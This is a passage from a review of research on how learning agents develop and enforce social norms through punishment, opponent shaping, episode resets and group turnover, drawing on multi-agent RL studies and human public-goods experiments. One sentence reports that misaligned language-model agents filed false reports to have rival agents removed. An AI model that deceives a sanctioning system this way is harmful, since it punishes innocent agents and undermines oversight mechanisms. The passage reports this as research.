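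A more basic limitation is that the game is not a social dilemma. As Dasgupta and Musolesi point out, berries are plentiful and no agent gains at the group's expense. An agent that eats the poison mainly harms itself, so following the taboo is in its own interest. The experiment shows how agents can learn to enforce a rule, but in a social dilemma they would have to enforce one that goes against the offender's interest.

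### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied two real dilemmas in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, and no longer told the agents what an offence was. The first was Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-harvesting environment in which a second hit costs 10 points. Its 16 players can replant berries in red, green or blue, and the more one colour dominates, the faster its berries ripen. Eight players get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight prefer green in the same way. Everyone gains if the group settles on one colour, but the players disagree about which, and each would rather eat than plant. In the second game, apples grow well only if the players concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

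An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats. Grey agents are therefore usually free-riders, and others can recognise them by their colour without having seen them free-ride.

Each agent has a second neural network, a classifier, that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees. Whenever an agent has another within range, its choice to fire or not becomes a training example for every agent's classifier. These agents also have a built-in reward for punishing, but only for punishing as the group does. An agent gets a small bonus if it fires when its classifier puts the probability of punishment at one half or more, and loses twice that amount if it fires when the probability is lower. The bonus was 0.2 points in the harvest game and 1 point, as much as an apple, in the cleaning game.

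At first the agents fire roughly at random, and by chance they hit some colours more than others. The classifiers learn this pattern and the bonus reinforces it, which creates a bandwagon. In 20 runs of the harvest game, the leading colour came to make up more than half of the berries on average, and groups earned more than groups of otherwise similar agents without classifiers. (Vinitsky and colleagues excluded the bonus from these earnings.) The total number of hits hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from whom the agents hit.

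Groups did not always settle on a good norm, and some settled on blue, which none of their members preferred. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines normative behaviour as behaviour encouraged by a conventional pattern of sanctioning, which people keep up because of its precedent. By this definition, Vinitsky's agents have something closer to a norm than Köster's agents in the earlier berry game, because they follow precedent, while Köster's punish because the environment rewards them for each marked target.

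The classifier also lets agents learn from the punishment of other agents. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns from its own rewards, so it learns nothing from seeing another agent punished. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats a sanction mainly as information for everyone who sees or hears of it, and names learning by observation as a challenge for standard reinforcement-learning models. In Vinitsky and colleagues' design, bystanders learn whom to punish, but each agent still learns to comply from the punishments it receives itself. When classifiers could learn only from punishments their own agent had observed, groups did better than without classifiers but worse than with full information.

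A serious weakness of the norm was that if the classifiers kept learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore had to stop the classifiers from learning after a fixed number of steps, 50 million in the cleaning game. One possible explanation is that once nobody free-rides, the classifier gets no new examples of free-riding being punished and stops classifying it as something the group disapproves of. Another is that agents still hit cooperators now and then while exploring, and the classifier learns to recommend this. The researchers could not tell from their experiments which explanation was right.

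### What happens when punishing does not pay

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether the reward for punishing matters. Five agents played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each, and could punish after each round. Each punishment took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. In one version, an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3. In the other, it got 12 back, for a net gain of 2. An agent that punished a cooperator always lost the full 10.

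Whether a norm of punishing defectors emerged depended on the punisher's payoff. Every population learned to punish and to cooperate when punishing a defector earned the punisher 2 points, but none learned to do either when it lost the punisher 3 points.

Reputation did not make up for the missing reward. Each agent had a public score that rose by 1 when it cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. In some populations, agents chose their partners by this score. Attracting better partners could in theory have offset the reward that punishers lost, but the agents did not learn this. The delay may be one reason, since agents chose partners only at the start of an episode and, with this experiment's discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts for about a third of its value.

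In the populations that did earn something by punishing, Dasgupta and Musolesi compared direct punishment, where the two players can punish each other, with third-party punishment, where uninvolved agents judge them.

| Who can punish | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The players themselves | Lowest | Highest |
| Third parties | Higher | Lower |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest |

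Third-party punishment produced more cooperation, but third parties went on punishing some cooperators, which reduces rewards. Players who punished each other directly punished mostly cooperators for about the first 140 episodes, and cooperation rose sharply only around episode 350. By then, though, they punished almost nobody but defectors. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the long period of defection gave the direct punishers many chances to practise punishing defectors, while the populations with third-party punishment became cooperative before everyone had learned to punish accurately.

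Choosing partners raised cooperation when agents used direct punishment, and it smoothed out a cycle in which cooperation rose, punishment lapsed and free-riding returned. It slowed learning slightly when they used third-party punishment.

In all three studies, a norm that works removes the offences on which agents practise enforcing it. This could explain the relapses in Köster's populations with one taboo, and is one explanation for the forgetful classifiers. It is also consistent with the cycles under direct punishment. A silly rule is one remedy, because agents still break it while they are learning.

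The ability to punish is not enough in other environments either. In Clean Up, a game from the widely used multi-agent collection Melting Pot, apples in an orchard stop growing unless players leave to clean a river. Any player can remove another for 50 steps by hitting it, but the environment gives no reward for doing so. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, found that only agents trained on the group's reward rather than their own learned to play Clean Up significantly better than at random.

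Recent work often avoids the problem by building punishment into the environment. In *LMFPPO-UBP* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents sit on a grid, each with four neighbours. Every agent takes part in five overlapping public goods games with five members each, and can contribute one unit to each game. An agent that contributes gives up 5 units and gets *r* units back, where *r* is the multiplier. Without punishment, contributing raises an agent's payoff only if *r* is above 5. The environment fines every defector 0.5 for each neighbour that cooperates. A defector with four cooperating neighbours therefore loses 2, and would do better by contributing if *r* is above 3. Cooperation spreads quickly, but the agents don't learn to punish. There is also no second-order free-riding, because no agent has to give up any of its payoff to punish others. Yang and colleagues note that most research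 combining punishment with deep reinforcement learning still relies on such external rules.

| Study | Who decides what an offence is | What a punisher earns by punishing an offender | What the offender loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | The environment | 15 points, after costs | 35 points |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | The agents, by precedent | A bonus of 0.2 or 1 point | 25 steps at the first hit; 10 points and 25 steps at the second |
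| Dasgupta and Musolesi | The environment | −3 or +2 points, after costs | 3 points |
| Yang and colleagues | The environment | Nothing, as no agent punishes | 0.5 points for each cooperating neighbour |

Agents may fail to comply even when punishment is dependable. In *NormGym* (2026), agents have to complete tasks while respecting a norm that they must work out for themselves. They earn 10 points for progress and lose 20 for a violation, and they can also observe public signals of sanctions. Without penalties, two kinds of neural network completed the task in 100 and 98.3 per cent of tests, but did so within the norm in only 6.7 and 8.7 per cent. With penalties, they succeeded within the norm in 8.0 and 12.7 per cent of tests, while task completion fell to 10.7 and 16.0 per cent. The penalties therefore mostly stopped the agents from finishing, although the version without them also dropped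 a smaller penalty for collisions, so the norm penalty may not account for the whole fall. With penalties, the first network succeeded within the norm in 12 of 150 tests, all involving norms about access, and never with norms about procedure, coordination or allocation.

In the berry game, by contrast, Köster's agents only had to avoid one colour and could eat something else straight away. An agent can learn from a penalty that something went wrong, but if the norm is complicated, it still has to find out what it should have done.

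### How long removal lasts

In several of these environments, agents can punish others by removing them, but the length of the removal varies greatly. In Clean Up, a removed agent returns after 50 steps. In the harvest game, the first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and the second removes it for another 25. In Territory, where players earn points by painting walls in their own colour, a player hit twice is removed for the rest of the episode. In Predator-Prey, eaten prey return after 200 steps, though this removal is hunting rather than punishment.

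An agent that is out of play loses the points it would have earned per step, multiplied by the number of steps it misses. In Territory, each wall yields an average of 0.01 points per step, so a player with 20 walls earns 0.2 points per step. The table shows how many points this player would lose if removal lasted as long as it does in each of the four games.

| Removal lasts | Loss with 1,000 steps left | Loss with 25 steps left | Loss with 1,000 steps left, discounted at γ = 0.99 |
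|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps, as in the harvest game | 5 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 50 steps, as in Clean Up | 10 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 200 steps, as in Predator-Prey | 40 | 5 | 17.3 |
| The rest of the episode, as in Territory | 200 | 5 | 20.0 |

An agent permanently removed early in an episode loses 40 times as much as one removed for 25 steps. Near the end, both lose the same amount, so even permanent removal deters little in the final steps.

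Discounting narrows the gap much further. For a learner with γ = 0.99, permanent removal is a loss of 20 points instead of 200, hardly more than removal for 200 steps. Adding an immediate deduction therefore deters such a learner more than extending a long absence does. The harvest game adds a deduction on the second hit. At 0.2 points a step, an agent loses 5 points from the first hit and 15 from the second, including the 10-point deduction.

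A removed player can also lose more than time. In one version of Melting Pot's Commons Harvest, two players start inside an area full of apples. A removed player always reappears outside that area and has to get past whoever is guarding the entrance. In Territory, all of a removed player's walls become unclaimed, and the others can paint them.

An agent may fire at a neighbour because it broke a norm or, selfishly, because it owns good walls, and the longer the removal lasts, the more the agent gains from the selfish choice. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, observed such abuse among language-model agents. In their simplest system, a single report removed the agent it named for the rest of a 15-round game. Some of the agents had been further trained on bad advice or insecure code. When agents competed for attention on social media or for users of a chatbot, these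 models filed many false reports against rivals, and well-behaved agents were removed nearly as fast as the others. In a shared fishery, where overfishing hurts everyone, the same models' reports were mostly accurate. A reward for punishing therefore supports a norm only if it depends on whether the target did something wrong, as in the designs of Köster and of Dasgupta and Musolesi.

### A habit in the weights and a record of offenders

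All these environments restart repeatedly during training, but the agents in the three main studies still built up norms across episodes. Those norms must be in the weights, since each restart clears the berries, the marks and the players' positions. The weights hold habits, such as "fire at marked agents" or "do not eat the red berries", but not a record of who ate a red berry in the last episode.

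The experiment by Dasgupta and Musolesi shows that such a habit needs little record of past behavior. Reputation scores persisted across episode resets, but the network that decided whether to punish received only the latest moves of the two players it was judging. Populations with direct punishment and random partners also learned to cooperate, though none of their networks received reputations. Adding reputations to the punishing network's input reduced cooperation. These results show that agents can sustain a norm by punishing what they have just seen. Older records may still be useful in other settings, because these agents met few situations in which one would have helped.

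None of the three studies varied the resets. They did not compare short episodes with long ones, compare reputations that survive a restart with reputations that vanish, or wipe one agent's memory while the others kept theirs. The way these agents store what they learn implies that a habit outlasts an episode reset, and training over many episodes confirms it. For all three studies, any claim about how much cooperation a group loses when the record disappears is an inference.

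Melting Pot's testing procedure comes closer to isolating what is in the weights. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) train a population, then stop all learning and place its members among agents they have never met. Their behavior then comes from their weights and what they observe during the episode. Some tests measure whether a visitor can pick up the local conventions without retraining. In the 2022 version, standard agents scored close to random on several groups of games and above random on most others, with much room for improvement. These scores measure only points, so they do not show whether a habit of punishing carried over.

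Further training can erase a habit in the weights, as the forgetful classifiers suggest, and a newcomer with different weights does not have it. But as long as the weights stay the same, an agent that has learned to hit free-riders can do so from the first steps of a new episode.

An agent that has learned to punish free-riders may not be able to tell who they are. In Vinitsky and colleagues' harvest game, every agent begins an episode grey, the colour that otherwise identifies a free-rider. Until it plants again, an agent that planted berries throughout the last episode looks the same as one that only ate them.

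## What an episode reset does to the incentive to punish

An offender can still learn from a penalty imposed before an episode reset. But the reset weakens the punishing agent's incentive, because punishing lowers its reward immediately, while the offender's behavior improves in later episodes, which don't count in the punishing agent's own training.

### Where the learner stops counting

Credit assignment is the step in learning that links an action to the rewards that follow it. A typical reinforcement-learning algorithm scores each action by the sum of the rewards from that action to the end of the episode. The environment marks the end with a "done" signal, and rewards after that signal don't count towards the scores of earlier actions.

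Suppose that agent B loses 2 points now by punishing agent A, and that the penalty makes A behave better in every later episode, which brings B 1 point each time. B would break even over three episodes and gain 7 points over ten. But an ordinary learner counts only the current episode, so it registers a loss of 2 and learns to stop punishing.

Ignoring the "done" signal would not be enough, because the algorithm also discounts later rewards. With 100-step episodes and the common discount factor of 0.99, all the later points together count as at most 0.58, however long the series, which is less than the loss of 2. B would need a discount factor of about 0.996 to break even over an endless series.

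### Early methods that count a partner's learning

An agent can instead choose its actions partly for their effect on what its partner will learn. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the partner might cooperate. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes two families of methods. In one, the agent's own update includes a model of how the partner learns. In the other, the agent plays many episodes against a learning partner and finds out by trial and error how to influence it.

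LOLA, from Foerster, Chen and colleagues' *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), belongs to the first family. An ordinary learner improves its policy against its partner's present weights, θ. A LOLA agent improves its policy against θ + Δθ, where Δθ is the partner's expected next update, and accounts for its own effect on Δθ. The paper tested both kinds of learner in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1, −2, 0 and −3. With 3 points added to each payoff, pairs of ordinary learners earned 1.02 points a round, barely more than constant defection brings, and pairs of LOLA agents earned 1.94. Most LOLA agents had learned something like tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. But LOLA needs the partner's weights, or an estimate of them, and it predicts only the partner's next update.

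*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduced M-FOS, which needs no model of how the partner learns. It treats a series of episodes as one larger game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next episode and the reward is what that policy earns. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS agents commonly learn to exploit ordinary learners but to reciprocate when they train against each other. Khan, Willi and colleagues simplified M-FOS to a single network called Shaper in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2024). Shaper's short-term memory carries over between episodes and is cleared only when a new series begins.

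### Counting reward over a whole series

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, worked out how an agent of this kind should assign credit. In their method, COALA-PG, naive agents remember only the current episode and update their weights after each one, while a learning-aware agent remembers every episode in a series and updates its weights only when the series ends. They call the series a meta-episode and the episodes within it inner episodes. The environment resets after each inner episode, but the learning-aware agent keeps its memory, and its algorithm ignores the "done" signals that mark these resets.

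Naive agents need a lot of experience for each update, so they play *B* copies of the game at once and learn from all of them together. This complicates the credit for any one action. In slightly condensed notation, the COALA-PG update follows

∇*J* = E[ Σ ∇log π(*a* | *h*) × (*N*/*B* + *L*) ].

*J* is the reward the learning-aware agent expects over the whole meta-episode, averaged over the *B* games, and ∇*J* is the direction in which to change its weights to increase *J*. E is the average over chance events, and Σ is the sum over every action the agent takes in all *B* games. π(*a* | *h*) is the probability of choosing action *a* after history *h*, which includes the earlier inner episodes. ∇log π(*a* | *h*) is the change in the weights that makes *a* more likely after *h*.

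The expression in brackets sets the size and direction of that change. *N* is the reward the agent still receives in the same game before the current inner episode ends. An ordinary learner would use only *N*. *L* is the reward from all later inner episodes, averaged over the *B* games because the partner's update changes its behaviour in all of them.

Dividing *N* by *B* can decide whether the agent learns to punish. In the earlier example, the punisher loses 2 points and gains 1 in each later episode. With 20 inner episodes and 16 parallel games, if agent B punishes in only one game, it loses 2 points there, but the partner learns from all 16 and changes only about a sixteenth as much as if B had punished in every game. *N* is therefore −2, and *L* is 19/16, or about 1.2. COALA-PG gives the punishment a credit of −2/16 + 19/16, or about +1.1. The M-FOS update does not divide *N* by *B*,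 so its credit is −2 + 19/16, or about −0.8. It would favour punishing only in series of 34 or more episodes.

Meulemans and colleagues also set the learning-aware agents' discount factor to 1, so a point in the last inner episode counts as much as a point in the first.

### Extortion, and how it turns into cooperation

Each meta-episode of the prisoner's dilemma had 20 inner episodes of ten rounds. Agents trained with COALA-PG against only naive partners learned to draw them into cooperating early in the meta-episode and exploit them towards the end, rather than to enforce fair play. In a simplified version of the game, the agents' policies closely resembled the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson described in 2012.

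An extorter punishes defection but rewards cooperation only just enough to make it worthwhile. For example, an extorter might always defect after its partner defects, and cooperate with a probability of 5/7 after its partner cooperates. With the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, the partner gives up 1 point each time it cooperates. In return, the extorter's next move brings it an extra 2 points with a probability of 5/7, or 1.43 points on average. The partner therefore gains by cooperating more, and a naive learner will learn to do so. If it ends up always cooperating, it earns 1.43 points a round and the extorter earns 2.29. Both earn more than the 1 point they would get from mutual defection, but the extorter's gain over that point is three times as large.

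When two such extorters meet, each returns only five in seven of the other's cooperative moves, so cooperation dies out and both end up with 1 point a round. But like the naive partner, each loses 1 point by making a cooperative move and gets 1.43 back, so both learn to cooperate more. As each returns cooperation more often, the other gains still more from offering it. When Meulemans and colleagues let two trained extorters learn against each other, the pair did become cooperative.

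Before they learn to cooperate, however, agents must learn to extort, and they do so only with partners they can observe learning. A group of only learning-aware agents defected because none changed its weights during a meta-episode, so none could observe how its behaviour affected another's learning. Meulemans and colleagues then trained agents that met naive partners three quarters of the time and one another otherwise, without telling them which kind of partner they faced. These agents cooperated with one another and extorted the naive ones. In the simplified game, even agents that initially always defected learned to cooperate in such a mixed group.

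The same reasoning explains why LOLA agents fail to cooperate when they look too far ahead. If they look only a few updates ahead, the partner they predict is still close to the real one, which is also trying to extort, and they learn to cooperate. If they look 20 updates ahead, they plan against a predicted partner that has already given in to extortion, so they try to extort each other and both earn little.

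*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) independently reproduced only some of these results. COALA-PG has no public code, so the team rebuilt it from its description. Agents trained with their version learned to exploit naive partners even faster than in the original, but did not learn to cooperate in a mixed group. They scored 0.035 on a measure of recovery, where the team required 0.5. The failure may come from a detail of the reconstruction. For now, the evidence that counting later episodes leads to exploitation is stronger than the evidence that it leads to cooperation.

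Results from Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, are further evidence that an agent can change a partner's behaviour across resets. DUOS learns a rule for adjusting an agent's policy after each match. By the end of a series of 50 matches of 20 rounds each, a naive partner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4 per cent. When the researchers replayed the series with the DUOS agent using its final policy throughout, the partner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent. The partner's cooperation therefore depended on how the agent's policy changed from match to match.

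DUOS agents also cooperated with copies of themselves in 93.4 per cent of rounds. But when two copies met in training, the algorithm gave each the average of their two rewards, so the result is weak evidence that selfish agents would learn to do so.

### Fewer hits in a polluted orchard

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the DUOS experiments, an agent could punish only by refusing to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues also tested CleanUp-lite, a game in which agents can zap each other. It is a two-player version of Clean Up, the Melting Pot game about a polluted river and an orchard, played on a grid of five by four cells. No apples grow when three or more cells of the river are dirty. A player can zap the other from up to two cells away, and the zap works nine times out of ten. Each successful zap freezes the target for 5 of the 64 steps in an episode, or up to 8 per cent of its time.

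Against naive partners, agents trained with COALA-PG earned more than agents trained with M-FOS or with a version of COALA-PG that ignored the parallel games. They got their partners to clean more and zap less. The naive partners also earned more with COALA-PG agents than with the others, since both players had more apples to pick. When learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group, they shared the cleaning more equally, and the zapping rate was lower than with naive partners alone.

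Agents that counted later episodes thus zapped less in this game. They may have learned to deter each other, so that they rarely needed to zap, or they may have learned that zapping mostly wastes both players' time. The reported rates do not show which explanation is right, because they cover all zaps, whether or not the target had neglected the river.

### Cooperation without memory of earlier episodes

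COALA-PG deals with the reset by carrying memory and credit past it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got cooperation without doing either. Their agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, remembered only the current game, and counted reward only until it ended. The choice of partners was unusual. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against a fixed strategy drawn at random. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the round before. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had.

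An agent in this position has to infer how its partner behaves from the partner's moves, and then adapt. Weis and colleagues call this in-context co-player inference. "In-context" means that the agent adapts through its short-term memory while its weights stay the same. Such an agent resembles a naive learner, except that it changes within one game instead of over many.

Weis and colleagues tested the stages separately. They first trained agents only against random fixed strategies, and the agents learned to find a good reply to an unfamiliar strategy within a single game. They then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its tendency to adapt. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and training then encoded this more cooperative behaviour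 in their weights.

Agents trained on the mixture of partners from the start also learned to cooperate with each other. This worked with a standard algorithm and with a new one, in which the agent predicts how the game will continue and simulates 15 rounds ahead before it moves. But the agents mostly defected against a partner once they had identified it as a fixed strategy that did not reciprocate as tit-for-tat does.

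Two variations of the experiment ended in mutual defection. In one, the researchers removed the fixed strategies, so that agents met only other learners and had little reason to develop the ability to adapt. An agent that does not adapt during a game cannot be extorted in it, and nothing then leads the pair away from defection. (For the new algorithm, the researchers also replaced the games between fixed strategies in its initial training data with random moves, so this variation changed two things at once.)

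In the other, they told each agent at the start what kind of partner it had, so it no longer had to infer this. An agent facing a fixed strategy received the strategy's probabilities, and an agent facing a learner received only a marker. The agent could then learn to play differently against the two kinds of partner, and it learned to defect against learners, as ordinary learners do.

Identifying the partner destroyed cooperation, even though enforcement usually depends on recognising offenders, because the marker removed the need to pay attention to the partner's moves. The marker contained no record of how the partner had behaved, so it gave no basis for punishment or reward.

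The standard algorithm was less reliable in the staged version. Pairs of extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection, depending on the run's random starting point. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, so backward induction would rule out cooperation between perfectly rational players. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as practically endless for networks as small as theirs, but more capable agents might learn to defect in the last round, and then in the rounds before it.

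### How long an episode has to be

Weis and colleagues' result suggests that a reset at the end of an episode need not prevent retaliation, as long as the episode leaves enough time to identify a defector and respond. As a rough calculation, suppose A defects from the first round of a game of *T* rounds, and B takes *k* rounds to recognise this and then defects until the end. Compared with mutual cooperation, A gains 1 point in each of the first *k* rounds and loses 1 in each of the remaining *T* − *k*. A therefore gains nothing overall by defecting if *T* is at least 2*k*. B can take up to 50 rounds to respond in a 100-round game, but only five in a ten-round game.

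Whether costly punishment benefits the punisher also depends on how quickly the offender reforms. If B loses 2 points by punishing A and gains 1 point for each round after A reforms, A must reform with at least three rounds left for B to come out ahead. An agent that changes only when training updates its weights, after the game, always reforms too late. An agent that adapts in context can reform in time, so punishing it can benefit even an ordinary learner, which counts reward only up to the reset.

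Weis and colleagues did not vary the length of the game, but Khan and colleagues did, in a different game called matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. The researchers trained Shaper against naive learners, with its memory intact or erased after every episode. In episodes of 100 rounds, Shaper won 0.5 points a round whether or not its memory was erased. In episodes of two rounds, it still won 0.5 points a round with its memory intact, but won nothing with its memory erased.

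This is the most direct evidence on the question, because the researchers changed only the memory and the length of the episode. The agent could evidently work out its partner's current policy from scratch in each episode when it had a hundred rounds, but not when it had two. But in matching pennies one player's gain is the other's loss, so the agent was exploiting its partner and had no cooperation to enforce. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison in a social dilemma with costly punishment.

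Memory of earlier episodes remained useful in another of Khan and colleagues' tests, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the partner stopped learning after two episodes and trying to influence it became pointless. On the scale where mutual cooperation brings 2 points, Shaper earned 2.2 a round, while a version without memory of earlier episodes earned 1.75. Shaper detected that its partner had stopped changing and switched to the best reply.

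A long episode does not help if the agents misread each other. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied a prisoner's dilemma of 5,000 rounds in which each intended move turned into its opposite with a fixed probability. Their agents estimated whether a defection was deliberate or accidental. Two such agents cooperated well when 5 per cent of moves went wrong. Cooperation collapsed between 10 and 15 per cent, and both players cooperated in only a quarter of rounds.

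Suppose 10 per cent of moves go wrong and an agent is 95 per cent sure that its partner means to cooperate. After seeing a defection, it should still put the probability of an accident at 68 per cent. If it was only 85 per cent sure beforehand, that probability falls to 39 per cent, and retaliation looks justified. The retaliation then makes the partner less sure, and the two agents drive each other into lasting defection. The same agents did not fall into this pattern against a partner that always played tit-for-tat, because that partner's policy did not shift with its beliefs. Retaliation across an episode therefore requires both time and moves that are clear enough to interpret.

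### What happens with more than two agents

All the cooperative results in these experiments come from two-player games, mostly the prisoner's dilemma. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a related method, Advantage Alignment, that can handle more than two agents. But Lee and colleagues could not reproduce its result even in the two-player prisoner's dilemma in any of six runs, though they had to rebuild that experiment because the public code does not include it.

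With two players, the agent that retaliates is also the victim, and it gets the whole benefit if its partner reforms. Retaliating by defecting even earns it an extra point that round, whatever the partner does. None of these experiments includes a bystander that gives up points to punish one agent for wronging another.

Second-order free-riding returns in a larger group, even if agents count rewards over more episodes. Suppose four agents share the benefit when one of them punishes an offender, so that each of the other three also receives 1 point in every later episode. An agent that counts four episodes gains 1 point overall by punishing if nobody else will. But if one of the others punishes instead, it gains 3 points and loses none.

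## Turnover and the passing of norms to newcomers

When a group replaces some of its members, enforcement can weaken in two ways. A member that is about to leave has no later rounds in which the others could punish it. Its replacement has never seen what the group punishes, so it may break the norm unknowingly or fail to punish others who break it. Norms can still outlast a group's members, as customs do in firms and towns.

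### Why members comply in a group that outlives them

Crémer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, explained how even selfish members can cooperate in a group with turnover. If members leave at different times, younger ones comply because they will later benefit when newcomers comply. Economists call this an overlapping-generations model.

For example, suppose each member of the four-player game with the common pot stays for four rounds, and a newcomer replaces the oldest member after every round. The group then always has one member in its first round, one in its second, one in its third and one in its last. Members contribute all 20 tokens in each of their first three rounds and nothing in their last. In each round, the three contributors earn 24 tokens each and the oldest member earns 44. Over four rounds, a member earns 3 × 24 + 44 = 116 tokens, compared with 80 if nobody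 ever contributed.

Suppose too that if any member free-rides before its last round, nobody contributes again. A member that free-rides in its third round earns 36 tokens instead of 24, but then earns 20 in its last round instead of 44, so it gains 12 and loses 24. A member that free-rides in its first round gains the same 12 but loses 32 over the next three rounds. A member therefore earns more by complying in every round except the last.

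The argument fails in a member's last round. The oldest member earns 44 tokens by keeping its endowment and would earn 32 by contributing, and nothing that happens afterwards affects it. Crémer's solution is to let the oldest member free-ride, because the prospect of doing the same later keeps younger members contributing. Kandori extended the argument in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (1992). If members stay long enough, their last rounds matter little, and the group can sustain almost any pattern of behavior that the folk theorem allows.

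Cooperation requires members to leave at different times. If all four arrive together and leave together after four rounds, they share a last round, and by backward induction nobody contributes in any round. Each member then earns 80 tokens, compared with 116 when departures are staggered, even though it stays for four rounds in both cases.

Newcomers must also learn of offences they did not see, or they will not help to punish them. Suppose the record of an offence survives each round with probability *s*, and everyone returns to the usual pattern once it is lost. Free-riding in the third round brings an expected loss of 24*s*, which cancels the gain of 12 if *s* is 0.5. For a member in its first round, the expected loss is 4*s* + 4*s*² + 24*s*³, which reaches 12 only when *s* is about 0.68. The newest member is the hardest to deter because its reward for complying is furthest away. An agent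 is also harder to deter if its operator might withdraw it early, since it may never reach its last round and receive that reward.

People contribute less when they are about to leave. *Cooperation between newcomers and incumbents* (Otten, Buskens and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Sonnemans and colleagues (1999) in which members of four-player groups changed groups on a schedule everyone knew. Participants cut their contributions just before they left and raised them substantially in their new group, much as Andreoni's participants did after his surprise restart.

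The overall effect of turnover varies between experiments. Duffy and Lafky (2016) found that groups sustained contributions for longer when new members periodically replaced old ones. Grund and colleagues (2015) found that groups contributed less when more of their members changed groups every round. Length of stay may explain some of this difference, because a member who moves every round is always in their last round with their group.

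### Newcomers who disagree with the group

Otten and colleagues tested what happens when a newcomer disagrees with a group about how much each member should contribute. They put 192 participants into 64 groups of three. Members had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute to a shared pot, and could spend one token to remove three from another member. For every token in the pot, one member of each group got back 0.75 tokens and the other two got 0.5. Some participants thought everyone should contribute equally, and others thought the member who benefited more should contribute more. After ten rounds, each group swapped one member with another group and played ten more. The newcomer shared the incumbents' view in one condition but not in the other.

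Disagreement between newcomers and incumbents did not clearly harm cooperation. After the swap, groups contributed 69 per cent of their tokens if the newcomer disagreed and 75 per cent if it agreed, a difference that could be due to chance. Newcomers followed their own view in the first round after the swap, but by the second they were contributing in line with the incumbents' view.

Punishment was part of the reason. Newcomers who gave a quarter of their tokens or less received 1.58 punishment points on average, twice as many as incumbents who gave as little. Participants usually gave more after being punished, and the increase was larger when the punishment was heavier. The same bias against newcomers appears outside the laboratory. Otten and colleagues cite a field experiment in Germany in which natives enforced the norm against littering on immigrants much more than immigrants enforced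 it on natives.

The newcomers changed their behaviour but kept their views about what was right. Members of groups with a dissenting newcomer also ended up agreeing less about what was appropriate. A newcomer who complies only because incumbents punish may not punish anyone once those incumbents have been replaced. The experiment had only one swap, so it did not test this.

Who left also mattered. After a swap, contributions tended to move in the same direction as the average amount that members considered appropriate. A group that loses its strictest member may therefore contribute less, even if the newcomer is willing to learn.

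*Cooperation in changing groups* (Otten, 2023) examined these questions in other settings. One study followed newcomers and incumbents in Ikariam, an online multiplayer game where groups share public goods. A laboratory study examined punishment and group change in smaller groups that belong to a larger one. A field experiment compared how travellers treated people from the native majority and from an ethnic minority who broke the rules by not paying their fare.

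### When people choose which group to join

An experimenter chose the newcomers in Otten and colleagues' groups. Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, let people move freely. In their main treatment, 128 participants, mostly in pools of 12, chose between four sets of rules at the start of each of 20 periods:

- no punishment;
- punishment by fellow members;
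- punishment by fellow members, after everyone has stated how much each member should contribute and seen the average;
- the same statement of the norm, with an elected member who alone can punish and whose costs everyone shares.

Almost nobody chose punishment by fellow members without a stated norm, the version most earlier experiments used. In the first period, 37 per cent chose no punishment, but from the third period on, more than 80 per cent chose one of the two options with a stated norm. Members of these groups contributed about 90 per cent of their tokens in the first period and soon contributed nearly all of them.

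The more cooperative people joined these groups first, so later arrivals entered a group that already had a high standard. They saw what each member had contributed in the previous period and the average of what members asked for. When Fehr and Williams removed the stated norm, groups that relied on punishment by fellow members cooperated significantly less over the first 12 periods. But in an earlier experiment by Fehr and Schurtenberger, stating a norm had no effect when nobody could punish.

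To separate the effect of the rules from the effect of who joined, the researchers assigned another 128 people to the same sequences of moves without giving them a choice. Groups with an elected punisher still reached high cooperation, but took considerably longer than groups whose members had chosen to join. An operator that replaces an agent similarly imposes a newcomer on the group, so such groups may also take longer to cooperate.

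### Advice from one generation to the next

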